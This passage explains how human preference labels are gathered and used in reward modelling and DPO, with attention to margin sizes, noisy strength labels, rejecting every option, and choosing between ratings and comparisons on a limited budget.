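The margin m is larger for stronger preferences, which pushes the winner's score r₁ further above the loser's score r₂. Meta later removed the margin for Llama 3.

The developer still has to choose the size of each margin. By default, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) spaces the margins equally, so three levels would have margins in the ratio 1:2:3. The labels only put the levels in order, so equal spacing is an assumption. If a dangerous medical error gets a margin of 3 and a small improvement in style gets a margin of 1, four small improvements outweigh the error.

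Labels of preference strength are also noisy. *ResponseRank* (2025) used labels that marked each preference as clear or slight, and found a gain of only 0.6 percentage points on a test of reward models, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). People's response times were not a useful sign of strength in that dataset. The NVIDIA study by Wang and colleagues had found a 1.2-point gain in accuracy from giving more weight to stronger preferences.

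Labellers may find it easier to say which of two preferences is stronger than to rate the strength of one with a number. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) proposes collecting these comparisons and giving the stronger preference a larger margin in training. Comparing preferences across prompts can show that avoiding a medical error in one answer matters more than improving the style of another, but it can't directly show whether avoiding the error matters more than two or ten such improvements combined.

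Developers can find out whether an answer is acceptable by letting labellers reject all the options. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) treats this rejection as an extra option with a score of 0, so a positive score means that an answer is acceptable. A system that writes several candidates could use this score to avoid returning the best of a bad set. A tie doesn't show whether the answers are acceptable, because they can be equally good or equally bad. People tolerate more mistakes in some contexts than others, so the threshold for an acceptable answer varies between prompts, and a positive score doesn't show how important a prompt is.

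Ratings and comparisons can also supplement each other. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing the error in individual scores lowers the upper bound on how often a reward model misorders pairs. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model can order every pair correctly and still give scores that are all too high. Wang and colleagues' most accurate reward model used both kinds of label.

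Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, designed a method for finding the best few items in a large pool, such as job applicants or language models, on a limited budget. At each step, the method estimates how much a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating of each item, or a comparison of each pair, would reduce the expected loss from picking the wrong items. It then chooses the rating or comparison that offers the largest reduction for its price. In simulations, it mostly used ratings at first to find the promising items and later used comparisons to separate items near the cut-off. When the budget is nearly spent, it switches to judgments that are likely to improve the final choice immediately.

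The simulations assumed that ratings were correct 75% of the time and comparisons 85%. When a comparison used twice as much of the budget as a rating, comparisons alone worked about as well as combining the two. When it used three times as much, the loss from wrong choices rose by 57 to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43 to 88% with the combined method. Using ratings alone was always worse, with 1.3 to 16 times the loss of the combined method. A fixed plan that used half the budget on ratings and then switched to comparisons was sometimes nearly as good as choosing adaptively.

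No people took part, so the results depend on these assumed costs and accuracies. In the robot study by White and colleagues, a comparison took about 1.6 times as long as a rating, which is below the ratio at which adding ratings made much difference in these results. The method also has a narrower aim than a reward model. Goldberger and Rudi deliberately give no credit for learning the pool's average quality, because it doesn't affect which items are best. A developer who also wants to know whether any of the answers are acceptable would have reason to collect more ratings than the method recommends.
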